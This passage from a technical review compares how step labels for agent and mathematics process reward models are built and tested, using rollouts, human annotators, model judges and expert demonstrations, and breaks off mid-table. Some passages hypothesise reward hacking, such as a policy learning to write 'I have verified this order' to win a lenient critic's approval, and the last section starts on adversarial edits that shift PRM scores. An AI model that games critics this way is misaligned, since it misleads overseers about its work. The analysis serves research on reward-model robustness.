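The temporal-difference labels, which take less compute, did better on all three benchmarks, though on WebShop the gap is only five or six of the 100 test tasks. The comparison also varies the training data as well as the labelling method. The rollouts branched from a single attempt per training task, whereas the temporal-difference labels came from 16 separate attempts, so that PRM was trained on more varied behaviour. Soft rollout labels might also have done better, since the hard rule has faults of its own.

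Another of Xi and colleagues' baselines copies the final outcome to every step. Choudhury's labels are equivalent to this when no history repeats and there is no discounting. In the same kind of search, this baseline scored 54.5 on WebShop and 44.3 on TextCraft, a crafting game where Xi and colleagues' method scored 56.7. On BabyAI it scored 89.1, almost as much as their method. Copying outcomes therefore seems to do much more harm in some environments than in others.

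### Sampling error

Even with a perfect outcome check, a few rollouts give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. The hard rule also adds bias, because a step with true success rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of at least one success in N rollouts.

| True success rate | Marked good with 4 rollouts | With 8 | With 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
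| 50% | 94% | >99% | >99% |

With eight rollouts, a step from which the policy fails nine times out of ten is still marked good 57% of the time. Using more rollouts raises that percentage and makes it harder to tell fairly good steps from very good ones, since both nearly always get a 1. Setlur and colleagues' provers have the same weakness when they get many attempts.

Wang and colleagues saw the effect when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four rollouts, the hard labels matched the human labels on 86% of the steps, but agreement fell as the number of rollouts increased, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Yet PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, so the bias may matter little when the PRM only has to rank finished solutions to fairly easy problems.

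Soft labels are right on average but noisy. At a true success rate of 50%, eight rollouts give a standard error of 0.18. Measurements of progress are noisier because progress is the difference between two such estimates. A step that leaves the success rate at 50% has a 45% chance of appearing to raise or lower it by at least 25 percentage points. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 0.05 would take 200 rollouts before the step and 200 after it.

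A PRM can average out random errors of this kind if it is trained on enough similar steps, but it can't remove the bias of the hard rule. A PRM that fits the eight-rollout labels perfectly will score a step with a 10% success rate at 0.57.

### Weak completers and strong ones

A step label measures the success of the particular completer that produced the rollouts, however many rollouts are used. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SCAN* using ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people marked the first mistake. Four completers each made eight attempts from every step, and a completer's predicted mistake was the first step from which all eight of its attempts failed.

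The predicted mistake sometimes came too early, because a completer that struggles with a problem may fail even after a correct step. Ding and colleagues found these errors mostly on problems that the completer seldom solved from scratch. A capable completer may instead repair a mistake and succeed, so the prediction sometimes came too late. With the stronger of the completers they examined, this happened mainly on problems that it usually solved.

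One correction divides the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. Suppose a weak completer succeeds 20% of the time both from scratch and after the step, and a strong one succeeds 80% of the time in both cases. The raw labels would be 0.2 and 0.8, but both corrected labels are 1. The corrected label is more like a measure of progress because it falls below 1 only when the completer is less likely to succeed after the step than from scratch, though the cap hides any improvement.

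The correction starts two steps before the predicted mistake, and earlier steps count as correct. Ding and colleagues also save compute by labelling only the failed solutions to problems that the completer usually solves. They put the compute used at 6% of that for ordinary rollout labelling.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, focus on mistakes that the completer later repairs. They compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K, using seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger completers were no better. In one example, a PRM trained on rollout labels gave a score of 0.89 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37.

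This agreement is much lower than the 86% that Wang and colleagues found. Their GSM8K problems are easier, and their sample of 160 steps is small. Their completer had also seen the questions during training, and its labels got much worse when they removed those questions.

To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues had a second language model check every successful ending for a later step that explicitly corrected the one being labelled. If there was one, that ending counted as a failure for the earlier step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. They then retrained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's score whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. This could entrench the PRM's own mistakes, but its score on ProcessBench, whose human labels played no part in the relabelling, rose from 30.4 with the original rollout labels to 44.3 after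 the first correction and 57.4 after the retraining.

Whether these labels count as wrong depends on what they should measure. Xie and colleagues want a measure of correctness, which shouldn't depend on which policy finishes the solution, while Choudhury wants a measure of the policy's own chance of success. Xi and colleagues point out that a web agent can click the wrong button and go back, so a high score for that click may be an accurate estimate of its value. The score is misleading if undoing the mistake has consequences that the outcome check ignores. For example, the refund agent might pay the wrong customer, reverse the payment and then pay the right one. If the check covers only the final balances, rollouts will mark the first payment as good.

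### How rollout labels compare with other sources

Ding and colleagues compile results for 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRMs trained on different labels. One of them, from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines rollout labels with supervision from a much larger model judge. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first mistake in faulty solutions and one for recognising fully correct solutions. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over four benchmarks.

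| Source of training labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 445,000 | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 69.3% |
| Rollouts and a large judge (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 70.1% |
| Corrected rollouts (Ding and colleagues) | 197,000 | 59.1 | 70.1% |

The datasets differ in size and in the solutions they contain, so the label source can't explain every difference in results. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on MATH, where their rollout labels beat PRM800K. They thought this was because they had four times as much data and because GPT-4 wrote PRM800K's solutions in a different style from their own policies.

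The PRM trained on plain rollout labels was still much worse at finding mistakes than the one trained on human labels. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, it located the first mistake in 7.4% of faulty solutions, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels. It recognised 93.8% of the correct solutions, so it was missing mistakes rather than marking everything as wrong. This is expected, because rollout labels count a step as good whenever the completer can still reach the correct answer from it.

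The gap in best-of-8 selection is only one or two percentage points. Rollout labels measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer, and best-of-8 selection requires little else. But a majority vote among the eight candidates, which needs no PRM, scored 68.7%, slightly higher than the PRM trained on plain rollout labels.

Choudhury, Lin and colleagues, and Xi and colleagues assess their step labels for agents mainly by how well the agents that use them perform. This evidence resembles the best-of-8 column more than the ProcessBench column. An agent's success rate can rise while its PRM still approves many faulty steps, as long as the agent usually recovers from them.

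## Step labels from people, model judges and demonstrations

Rollout labels miss faults that the agent later repairs. A person or a language model can catch these faults by reading the step itself, without rerunning the task or returning the environment to an intermediate state. Recorded expert attempts can also provide labels, on the assumption that the expert's steps are better than the policy's.

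### Human labels for 8,509 agent steps

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four agent benchmarks, τ²-Bench, HotpotQA, GAIA and BFCL. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA tasks require web research, and BFCL tests calls to software functions. Five policies, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5, attempted every task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 agent steps.

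Two annotators independently labelled the steps of each trajectory +1, 0 or −1, carrying an error over to later steps that depended on it until the agent corrected it. They then settled disagreements by discussion. All annotators had a computer science degree and at least a year's experience with language models, and had passed a qualifying test.

Such a scheme requires many small decisions, and Fan and colleagues specify some of them in their prompt for models doing the same job. The labeller must judge a step by what the agent knew at the time. A step that breaks one of the shop's rules gets −1. An opening greeting gets +1, as does following a specific instruction from the user, even if it departs from the overall goal.

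The two annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most steps are correct and two careless annotators who nearly always wrote +1 would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa was 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The observed agreement was therefore about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

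GAIA and τ²-Bench were hard to label consistently in pilot studies, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions, along with labels suggested by three language models, and told them to check every step for themselves. The final labels matched the models' suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators didn't just copy them.

The suggestions may still have pulled both annotators towards the same answers. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the suggestions, and their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier rather than adding much bias. But the test can't separate these effects, because removing the suggestions would lower agreement in either case. A more direct test would check whether the original labels match the models' suggestions more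 often than the new labels do. For now, 84% is the safer estimate of how well other people could reproduce these labels.

People can also label progress instead of correctness. *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate a desktop computer, and it counts a step as correct if it raises the attempt's chance of success. Suppose a shop requires its agents to check the refund rules before paying a refund, and an agent refunds a kettle without checking, but the kettle happens to qualify. *CUARewardBench* would count the payment as correct because it raises the chance of success, but Fan and colleagues' scheme would give it −1.

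Annotators for *CUARewardBench* found it hard to identify redundant steps, which leave the chance of success unchanged, so the benchmark largely omits them. It concentrates on helpful actions that weren't obvious and harmful ones that looked reasonable. Its 272 trajectories yielded 182 good actions and 164 bad ones. This selection makes the test demanding, but it can't show whether a critic would penalise redundant steps such as a repeated order look-up, which a policy might use to collect extra reward.

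Human labelling takes a lot of time even when people don't judge every step separately. For *OSReward* (2026), another benchmark for computer-using agents, three people read each trajectory in full and gave a verdict on the whole attempt. This took roughly 800 hours, including reviews and rechecks.

A fairly small set of step labels can improve a critic. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on 800 of their trajectories, rewarding it for matching the human labels. Its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. If they divided the trajectories at random, the training set included other attempts at the same tasks, so accuracy on new tasks could be lower.

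### How badly a copied outcome labels steps

The easiest way to label steps is to copy the final outcome to all of them. Fan and colleagues' human labels make it possible to estimate how often the copied labels are wrong.

| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed attempts | Incorrect steps in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% |
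| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% |

If each step were labeled with the outcome of its attempt, nearly two thirds of the steps in failed BFCL attempts would be marked bad even though they were correct. Compared with BFCL, HotpotQA has fewer correct steps in its failed attempts and more faults in its successful ones. On HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at the first step, often because of a malformed tool call, and an agent can recover by calling the tool again correctly.

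Copying an attempt's outcome to each of its steps matches the human label on 88% of steps in successful attempts and 49% in failed ones, or roughly 65% overall when weighted by the number of steps. Marking every step as correct would match on about 63%, so the outcome of a single attempt adds very little information about which steps are sound.

This comparison makes copied outcomes look worse than they are for estimating value, because their errors can average out when the same history is repeated many times. In practice, agents seldom repeat a history often enough for that to happen.

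The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of a policy. The smallest policy had the lowest success rate of the five but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make further mistakes.

### Labels from a model judge

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the annotator. DeepSeek-R1 first answered factual questions with the help of a search engine. It then read each of the resulting trajectories in full and gave every search two marks, each 0 or 1. The *necessity* mark is 1 if the search made real progress towards the answer, and the *quality* mark is 1 if the query was clear and precise. The label is their product:

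s = s_necessity × s_quality

If the refund agent looked up the same order twice, the second call would get 1 for quality but 0 for necessity, and so 0 overall. A necessary but vaguely worded search would also get 0 overall, because the judge's prompt requires a quality mark of 0 even when the flaw is minor and the search would probably still return something useful.

The product loses some information that Fan and colleagues' scheme keeps. A harmless extra look-up and a refund to the wrong card would both get 0, although only the refund does damage. Whether a call is necessary also depends on the model making it. In one example from a version of the method for Python tools, the judge marked a program that multiplied 8, 0.25, 2 and 0.125 as unnecessary because the calculation is easy by hand. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters may need that program more than DeepSeek-R1.

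Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter PRM, the Tool-call Reward Model (TRM), on 10,000 labelled trajectories. TRM scores a call only after receiving the tool's response, so it can't stop a bad call from running.

Ma and colleagues had people check the labels on 100 trajectories, and the necessity and quality labels were each right 89% of the time. The product of the two labels could be right as little as 78% of the time, if the two kinds of error fell on different calls and each error changed the product. The labels agreed with a panel of three models, which included DeepSeek-R1 itself, 86% of the time for necessity and 75% for quality. Whether a query is good seems to be more a matter of opinion than whether the agent needed to search.

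Hindsight can also distort the labels, because the judge was given each full trajectory, whereas TRM gets only the prefix. Suppose the refund agent searches for an order by email address, finds nothing, and then finds it by phone number. A judge given both searches may label the first one unnecessary, even though it was sensible to try. Training reduces this problem, because a PRM given only the prefix learns the average label for similar prefixes. But the label still mixes how sensible a call was with how well it happened to turn out.

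Hindsight can also improve a label, since a later tool response may expose a false assumption. The judge's prompt doesn't include the correct answer, so this labelling needs no answer key. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) goes further and trains a PRM directly on a judge's probabilities, without step or outcome labels. A PRM trained this way has no independent evidence to correct the judge's mistakes.

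### What the judge labels added in training

Ma and colleagues then used TRM's scores alongside the outcome reward in reinforcement learning. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 32.75 to 34.93. They ran eight comparisons across two policy sizes, PPO and GRPO, and either a search engine or Python for mathematics problems. Adding TRM raised the average in all eight, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. In a further test with many tools, for tasks such as travel planning and library management, the score rose from 39.7 to 43.3.

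These gains are consistent but modest. By comparison, switching the 3-billion-parameter policy from PPO to GRPO, without step scores, raised its average by almost ten points. The gain from TRM also depends on its weight relative to the outcome reward. With PPO, a weight of 0.05 gave the 34.93, but weights of 0.01 and 0.3 gave 32.17 and 30.56, both below the result without TRM. Ma and colleagues chose the weight using results on the same seven benchmarks, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high.

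They also trained the same policy with several other signals.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| TRM (necessity × quality) | 34.93 |
| TRM's scores combined into one score per trajectory | 33.58 |
| Outcome reward only | 32.75 |
| Necessity marks only | 32.29 |
| Labels for whether a call can lead to a correct answer | 31.86 |
| Quality marks only | 31.07 |
| A model's score for the whole trajectory | 29.90 |

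Neither criterion was enough by itself. With quality marks only, the policy made almost four searches per question, because a well-written query earned a reward even when the agent didn't need the information. With both criteria, it made 2.75. With necessity marks only, it searched about as often but scored lower.

Ma and colleagues present the fifth row as Choudhury's AgentPRM. They describe it as labelling each call by whether that call can eventually lead to a correct answer, which sounds closer to Math-Shepherd's hard rule than to Choudhury's averages. Whichever method they used, its labels did worse than using no step labels.

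The three-point gap between that row and TRM doesn't show that judging is a better method than running rollouts. DeepSeek-R1 is far more capable than the policy, so its labels contain knowledge that the policy's own successes and failures don't, and a policy might gain from a stronger model's judgments in almost any form.

Ma and colleagues tried to rule this out with two controls. Training on a single score for the whole trajectory gave 29.90, so the stronger model's judgments did not help in every form. Combining TRM's own scores into one number per trajectory gave 33.58, an improvement of about 40% of the full gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from attaching scores to particular calls. Neither control tests labels from a judge no stronger than the policy, which would separate the effect of the method from that of the stronger model.

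### Labels from expert demonstrations

Choudhury developed a second method, InversePRM, for tasks where nobody can check the outcome but an expert's trajectories are available. It labels the expert's steps 1 and the policy's own steps 0, and trains the PRM to tell them apart. The quantity it uses to separate them is

Q(*s*, *a*) − γQ(*s′*, *a′*)

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is an action that the current policy would take there. Since Q is the total reward from a point onward, this difference is the reward for one step. The policy then trains on Q in the same way as in AgentPRM, and its new attempts join the examples labelled 0 for the next round.

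Suppose the expert and the policy reach the same state equally often, and the PRM separates their steps as well as possible. The reward for a step is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes it to how often the policy does. The refund agent's policy checked the rules 40% of the time and paid immediately 60% of the time. If an expert checks 90% of the time and pays immediately 10% of the time, checking gets a reward of log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 and paying immediately gets log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. A step that both take equally often gets a reward of 0, so labelling all the policy's steps 0 does not penalize it for ordinary good steps.

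A PRM trained on expert demonstrations measures how closely a step resembles the expert's, so it scores a sound approach that the expert never uses as low as a mistake. The PRM may also learn to recognise the expert's writing, because an agent's action includes its reasoning text. In Choudhury's experiment, the expert was a different and larger model than the policy, so differences in wording could have made the expert's steps easier to identify.

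The expert had 8 billion parameters and succeeded in 91.0% of the ALFWorld test games. A policy trained to copy 10,000 of its demonstrations succeeded in only 63.4%. With the same demonstrations, InversePRM raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Choudhury's explanation is that a policy that has only copied an expert struggles to recover from mistakes once it leaves the expert's path, while InversePRM has the policy practise in the environment.

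InversePRM led AgentPRM by about nine percentage points after one round, but by only one game out of 134 after the second. Choudhury describes InversePRM as more sample-efficient, which is true if only the policy's attempts are counted. That count excludes the resources used to train the expert, which had itself learned from GPT-4o's feedback.

Better labels may not be the main reason for InversePRM's early lead. In a separate experiment, Choudhury kept the outcome-based PRM unchanged and took half of the policy's training states from the expert's attempts, which raised first-round success from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the policy to explore different strategies during training, with no expert data, raised it to 84%. Neither change altered the labels, yet both matched or came close to InversePRM's first-round success. The policy's main difficulty at that stage was probably finding good actions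 to learn from.

### Three kinds of reward model on the same tasks

Ma and colleagues found that labels from a judge did better than labels based on later success. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, got the opposite ranking when they compared three reward models on nine agent benchmarks. (AgentRM is separate from both of the methods called AgentPRM.)

Their *explicit* model learned values from a tree search, much as in QLASS, but with averages instead of maximums. The search ran on training tasks from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The *implicit* model learned only from the outcomes of whole attempts. It is a language model that scores each step as

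β · log [π_θ(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*)]

where π_θ is the trained model, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling factor. Training adjusts π_θ until the sum of these scores over an attempt predicts its outcome, so step scores emerge without any step labels. The third model was a judge with 8 billion parameters and no special training, which Xia and colleagues prompted to choose the best attempt.

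The policy, also with 8 billion parameters, made five attempts at each task, and each reward model picked one. The table gives the average over all nine benchmarks and the scores on the two that focus on tools.

| How the attempt was chosen | All nine | ToolQuery | ToolOperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 52.7 | 76.1 | 41.6 |
| Explicit model | 61.5 | 82.1 | 43.9 |
| Implicit model | 54.7 | 81.2 | 38.8 |
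| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 83.1 | 41.9 |

Overall, the explicit model was clearly the best, and the judge did slightly worse than making no choice. The judge was much closer to the explicit model on the tool benchmarks, and it came first on ToolQuery. Xia and colleagues suggest that judges do better on simpler tasks with fewer possible actions. A judge may also be able to tell from the text alone whether a database query matches a question, whereas choosing between searching the shelf and the cupboard in a household game takes experience of that game.

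The results of Xia and colleagues conflict less with those of Ma and colleagues than they seem to. Ma and colleagues used a much stronger model as the judge and trained a PRM on its labels for search and programming tasks. Xia and colleagues prompted a small judge to choose between finished attempts, mostly in games and simulated environments, without asking it to label steps. The results suggest that the strength of the judge and the type of task matter more than whether the labels come from a judge reading the steps or from rollouts.

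The explicit model's labels came from an 8-billion-parameter policy, but the model also helped a 70-billion-parameter one. Using it to choose among five attempts raised the larger policy's average from 62.4 to 74.9. An estimate of one policy's success rate can evidently help with another policy. Setlur and colleagues similarly found that a weaker prover helped a stronger policy in mathematics.

Xia and colleagues also retrained the explicit model with parts of its input missing. Its average fell only from 61.5 to 61.2 without the environment's responses, and to 58.3 when they also removed the agent's reasoning, which left little more than a list of actions. On ToolQuery, the actions alone did slightly better than the full input. A model can evidently pick out good attempts largely by the pattern of their actions. But without the tool's responses, it can't detect that a £400 refund doesn't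 match a £40 order. The full model receives those responses, though these results give little reason to think that it checks the actions against them.

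## Tests of step scores on fixed trajectories

Developers can directly test whether a critic checks an agent's actions by giving it finished trajectories that people have labelled and comparing its labels with theirs. Because every critic gets the same trajectories, developers can easily compare many critics and repeat the test exactly. The results show how often a critic finds the errors that a particular set of policies made.

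Tests on fixed trajectories don't show whether step scores would stay accurate if a policy trained on them. Training makes overrated steps more common, including ones that were rare in the test. Suppose a critic's only fault is to approve any refund after the agent writes "I have verified this order", even when the agent has verified nothing. If this error occurs in one of every thousand test steps, the critic is 99.9% accurate. A policy that trains on its scores could learn to write the sentence in every attempt, and the critic would then approve every unverified refund.

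### Step accuracy and first-error accuracy

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as critics on AgentProcessBench, which has 1,000 trajectories with a human label of +1, 0 or −1 for every agent step. All 20 were general-purpose models, not PRMs. Each received the same prompt, the tool descriptions and a complete trajectory, and labelled all the agent's steps. Seeing the complete trajectory makes this easier than scoring an action before the tool responds, although the prompt included an instruction to avoid hindsight.

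*Step accuracy* is the share of steps where the critic's label matches the human label. It pools the steps of all trajectories, so long trajectories count for more. *First-error accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the critic's first −1 falls on the same step as the annotators' first −1. A trajectory also counts as a match if neither marked any step −1.

Locating the first error is usually a stricter test than matching step labels. If a refund agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 15 and never corrects it, steps 5 to 15 are all labeled −1. A critic that starts giving −1 at step 6 matches 14 of the 15 labels, or 93%, but gets no credit for finding the first error.

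| Critic | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5-Thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, scored highest on both measures. Its step accuracy may be close to the limit of what these labels can measure, since a second group of people matched the original labels on only 84% of steps. The best open model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, at 68.5%, though Fan and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 as commercial services. The annotators had seen suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which could have favoured those two models, but both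 Gemini versions still had higher step accuracy.

Some of these scores are unimpressive when compared with a trivial baseline. A critic that marked every step +1 would match about 63% of the labels, and eight of the 11 open models did worse. On BFCL, which tests calls to software functions, the same critic would match about 77%, and only three of the 20 models beat it. On GAIA, the web research benchmark, it would match only about 38%, so a step accuracy of 60% is poor on BFCL but fairly good on GAIA.

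All the models also did worse on the longest quarter of the trajectories, where step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. This matters for customer service agents because first errors in τ²-Bench tend to come late in the conversation, when the agent breaks a shop rule or misreads a new request.

### Lenient critics

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two critics, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both gave +1 too often, whatever the true label, and the bias was stronger in the Qwen model. Both also had more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or incorrect ones, most often mistaking them for correct ones. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the result several turns later, so the step alone is little evidence either way.

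The critics also missed small factual errors in long texts, repeats of actions that had already failed, and subtle faults in tool calls. They were sometimes too strict, marking a sound step as wrong because it broke a rule that didn't exist, but overall they were biased towards approval. In training, a pointless second look-up would therefore often earn the same score as a useful first one.

Critic models also miss many of the errors that computer-using agents make. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label 5,634 steps that these agents took in 177 applications. Only about 500 of the steps were errors, so a critic that approved every step would be about 91% accurate. They therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the critic flags).

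The best critic caught 43.0% of the errors (recall), and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were actual errors (precision), for an F1 of 45.7. The test was harder than everyday use because Wan and colleagues kept only trajectories whose outcome their own system couldn't judge with confidence.

### Why stopping early looks good

Combining step labels into a single number can mislead, even when every label is accurate. For example, the smallest policy in AgentProcessBench had a relatively high share of correct steps because it stopped early on hard tasks.

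Suppose two refund agents each take three correct steps and then make the same mistake at step 4. The first gives up there, so three of its four steps are correct, or 75%. The second takes eight more steps that all depend on the mistake. Fan and colleagues' labelling rule gives each of these the same −1 as the mistake, so three of the agent's 12 steps are correct, or 25%. The two agents are equally good up to the mistake and both fail the task, but the one that gives up scores three times as high.

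Comparing the position of the first error would avoid the problem, because both agents make their first error at step 4. Counting correct steps instead of taking their share would also treat the two agents alike, but it has the opposite weakness of favouring long attempts.

### Choosing among eight attempts

The choice between a count and a share made a practical difference when Fan and colleagues had critics choose among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks. They tried four rules:

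- **Outcome only:** take the first attempt that the critic judges successful overall.
- **Count:** take the attempt with the most +1 steps.
- **Share:** take the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps.
- **Two-stage:** keep the attempts that the critic judges successful, then use the step labels to choose between them.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Rule | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview |
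|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.7 | 35.9 | 47.2 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Count | 41.5 | 45.3 | 37.7 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Share | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Two-stage | 43.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 64.2 | 58.5 |

A majority vote among the eight answers solved 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have solved 77.4%. Fan and colleagues describe the models in this table as generators of the attempts, but elsewhere describe the same figures as results for step evaluators. The models are more likely to be the evaluators, because if each had generated its own attempts, the majority-vote and perfect-selector results would differ from model to model.

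All these percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were only about 53 tasks. If so, a gap of 3.8 points is a difference of two tasks.

The two-stage rule beat the outcome-only rule with all five critics, but by only one task each with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini, and by three, four and eight tasks with the others. The outcome-only rule is a weak baseline because it takes the first attempt that passes. Compared with the majority vote, which needs no critic, the two-stage rule solved eight more tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and five more with Gemini. With the other three critics, the difference ranged from one more task to three fewer. So step labels clearly helped only when they came from a strong critic.

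The share rule beat the count rule with every critic, by two to four tasks. Failed GAIA attempts in AgentProcessBench have 7.8 agent steps on average and successful ones 4.0, so counting +1 steps tends to favour failing attempts. The share rule's preference for short attempts probably did little harm here, because short attempts succeeded more often.

Fan and colleagues also had three critics judge each step without carrying an error over to the steps that depended on it. With this change, the two-stage rule solved seven fewer tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and three fewer with Gemini, but two more with DeepSeek-V3.2. Carrying errors over helps if the critic is right about the first one, but otherwise the false alarm spreads to later steps.

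### Choosing between two actions

A critic that only chooses among finished attempts can't stop an agent from making a bad payment. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether critics can pick the right action during an attempt. Each case contains the history so far, descriptions of the tools, a correct next action and a plausible but incorrect one. The critic chooses between the two actions, so random guessing would be right half the time.

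Li and colleagues built the cases from four existing tool-use benchmarks in two ways. In *offline sampling*, a policy proposes an action at one point of a reference solution. If the proposal uses a different tool or different key arguments from the reference, it becomes the incorrect option. In *online sampling*, the policy attempts the whole task, and a language model reads each failed attempt, finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected action. Offline sampling isolates single mistakes, while online sampling gives the critic the kind of history that a failing agent produces.

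Both methods can produce bad labels, because an action that differs from the reference may still be sound and the language model may pick the wrong step. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku vote on whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better. They kept the cases with three votes in favour, dropped those with none, and had people check some of the rest. In a random sample of 100 cases, the models' verdicts agreed with human judgment 96% of the time. The main text gives the benchmark's size as 984 cases, while an appendix gives it as 987, with 445 in the test set.

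| Critic | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Math-Shepherd (maths PRM) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Web-Shepherd (web PRM) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
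| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Li and colleagues tested four PRMs built for mathematics or web navigation. The models' averages ranged from 49.2% to 52.8%, about the same as guessing, so what they had learned about steps in those fields did little to help them judge tool calls.

The three ToolPRM models started from Qwen3-4B and trained on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. ToolPRM-Base learned to name the correct action, and ToolPRM-CoT also learned to copy a larger model's reasoning. ToolPRM-GRPO used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing correctly. GTA and ToolTalk contributed no training cases, so they show how well each method works on new tools. The untrained model averaged 64.9% on these two benchmarks. ToolPRM-Base fell to 51.6% and ToolPRM-CoT to 56.0%, while ToolPRM-GRPO rose to 79.0%.

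ToolPRM-GRPO also had the highest overall average, but only because of BFCL. On the other three benchmarks it averaged 76.0%, while the commercial models GPT-5, Claude-4.5-haiku and Gemini-2.5-flash averaged 84% to 85%. On BFCL those three scored between 40.8% and 45.9%, which is worse than guessing.

That result is strange, because GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku had voted on the labels and then, as critics, disagreed with more than half of them. The voters may have been split on many BFCL cases. The models may also answer differently when nobody tells them which action is supposedly correct. In one BFCL case, the correct action is to change directory before copying some files, because the copy tool accepts only local names. A model trained on similar cases can learn such conventions, which would explain ToolPRM-GRPO's 86.4%. Some of the labels could also be wrong.

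Li and colleagues tested whether the benchmark is useful in practice by using different critics to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Critics with higher accuracy on the benchmark improved the agents more, and those below 50% often made them worse. This supports using the benchmark to pick a critic for best-of-N, but it is weaker evidence about training, where the critic's scores must also be comparable between different points in a trajectory. The benchmark also can't measure leniency, because a critic that would approve both actions still has to pick one.

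### Rewording and corrupting mathematics solutions

Another kind of test edits a trajectory and measures how much its score changes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this with two 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They scored each solution from 0 to 1, using the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step score for the Skywork PRM. GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, and the researchers checked by hand the cases in which the score changed by more than 0.5.

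| Edit | Mean change, Qwen PRM | Mean change, Skywork PRM |
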